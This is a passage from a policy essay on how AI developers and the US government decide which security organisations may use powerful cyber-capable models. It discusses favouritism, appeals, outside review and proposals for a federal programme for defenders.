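The R Street Institute argues that companies in such a system spend money on lawyers, lobbyists and public relations to win favour, instead of on research. Large companies can afford this more easily, and the first ones admitted may set standards that suit themselves.

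However, the institute also says that comparable models are available elsewhere. It cites open models and a system that the Japanese company Sakana AI says matches Fable and Mythos. If the alternatives are that good, a vendor that OpenAI and Anthropic reject can use them too, and the two companies have less power than the institute fears.

Open-weight models still lag in cybersecurity, so a vendor denied access is at a real but limited disadvantage. It could still lose a contract with a bank that wants the best available protection. In June, Axios treated it as an open question whether companies with access would build products that others couldn't match.

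### Criteria, appeals and outside review

Publishing the criteria for access makes favouritism harder. Anthropic's list of accepted documents prevents it better than OpenAI's broader factors, because two reviewers could easily apply those factors differently to the same five-person firm.

Applicants who are turned down have few options. Anthropic lets them reapply after a week, which helps if they have found better evidence but not if they think the reviewer made a mistake. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" when it sees activity that violates its policies.

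OpenAI found a technical problem in its verification process, corrected it and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised and said the error was its own, but the users had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of getting their access back. Removing access may have been necessary if the accounts had never been properly checked. A faster review would still have been fairer, because some users may have been in the middle of urgent work.

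Developers have good reason to keep some details of their fraud checks secret. If OpenAI told a fraudster which check had exposed a false passport, the fraudster could avoid the same mistake next time. But this doesn't justify secrecy about what an honest applicant has to provide. A developer can publish the list of acceptable evidence while hiding the signs it uses to detect fraud, and can have a second person review a disputed case without revealing those signs to the applicant.

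An outside reviewer could test for favouritism by sampling decisions and comparing applicants with similar evidence. If the developer had rejected small firms much more often than large ones with the same documents, it would have to explain why. The reviewer could also check whether the developer treated vendors that compete with its own products differently. Such a review would take weeks, so it would improve later decisions but wouldn't help a company under attack today. That company would need a separate emergency appeal, through which the developer could grant a few days of closely monitored access.

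### What the US government already decides

The US government helps Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access, the company's highest access tier. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that existing members of Project Glasswing will move into this tier. Glasswing had grown to about 200 organisations, so the government's role could extend well beyond specialists who test power grids.

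Involving the government makes sense because it may have intelligence that an applicant is a front for a hostile state, and because a mistake at this level could endanger a power grid or a network that moves money between banks. But Anthropic's rules don't specify whether the government can veto an applicant or what standard the government applies. Glasswing has members in more than 15 countries, so a foreign company may need approval from a government in which it has no vote, and it might not be able to challenge the decision.

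In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, to keep them from attackers. According to the R Street Institute, the ban caused everyone to lose access, including defenders in the US and allied countries.

### Proposals for a federal programme

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the government to get strong models to more defenders. They see the developers' programmes as useful but too focused on access, and propose that the White House lead a three-part federal strategy.

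Under the first part, a task force including the intelligence agencies would identify the federal networks and critical infrastructure that would benefit most. The government would then negotiate agreements with developers for access to current and future models. The agreements would include cheaper models as well as the strongest ones, because defenders with many systems can't afford to run Mythos on all of them. They would also cover the security of the models and of the data the programme generates, since a list of unrepaired flaws in federal networks, for example, would be very valuable to a spy.

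The second part would use AI to repair software that the government owns. Glasswing's members work on commercial and open-source products, but agencies also depend on code written for the government. No one outside the government is responsible for finding and patching flaws in that code.

The third part would help organisations use their access to protect themselves. Federal agencies would try out automated penetration testing on government networks. If the trials went well, the government could offer tests to states, cities and infrastructure operators. National laboratories and AI developers would also build tools that recommend other precautions when an operator can't install a patch. For example, a hospital might isolate a vulnerable scanner from the rest of its network until it can safely take the machine out of service.

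An earlier memo, IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, recommended grants, training and technical assistance for local governments and infrastructure operators. It also recommended incentives for developers to serve important defenders, and additional free public tools such as Ghidra, the National Security Agency's software analysis program. These measures would address the shortage of money and staff more directly than another access tier would.

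### For and against a public gatekeeper

A government could decide who may use the strongest models. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt don't propose this, but part of their argument supports it. Developers can't see classified intelligence about attackers, and they know less than the government about which systems the country depends on. A public body would also have no products to sell, so it could give priority to a rural water supplier that would never be a profitable customer. A legislature could require the body to publish its reasons and hear appeals.

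The R Street Institute thinks officials would often misunderstand the technology and listen mainly to large companies. It would rather let customers choose among widely available models. Small companies would have to prepare applications and might wait longer for an answer. Officials would also have a reason to be overcautious, because the public would blame them for approving an attacker but would rarely hear about a hospital they refused.

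The June ban supports the institute's worry about clumsy decisions, but it doesn't show that a specialised body with clear rules would do as badly. The institute also plays down the danger of unrestricted access, which would give attackers each stronger model before defenders had used it to fix much.

Governments seem better suited to providing money, setting priorities and handling appeals than to making routine approvals. A public programme could pay for engineers at water companies and require developers to give rejected applicants a fair hearing. Developers could keep making the everyday decisions, which sometimes have to come within hours. A government check seems worth the delay for the few customers who test power grids and bank networks by attacking them, provided applicants can find out who made the decision and challenge it. Defenders abroad would need an equivalent programme from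 their own governments or from groups such as NATO, because a US programme would put American systems first.
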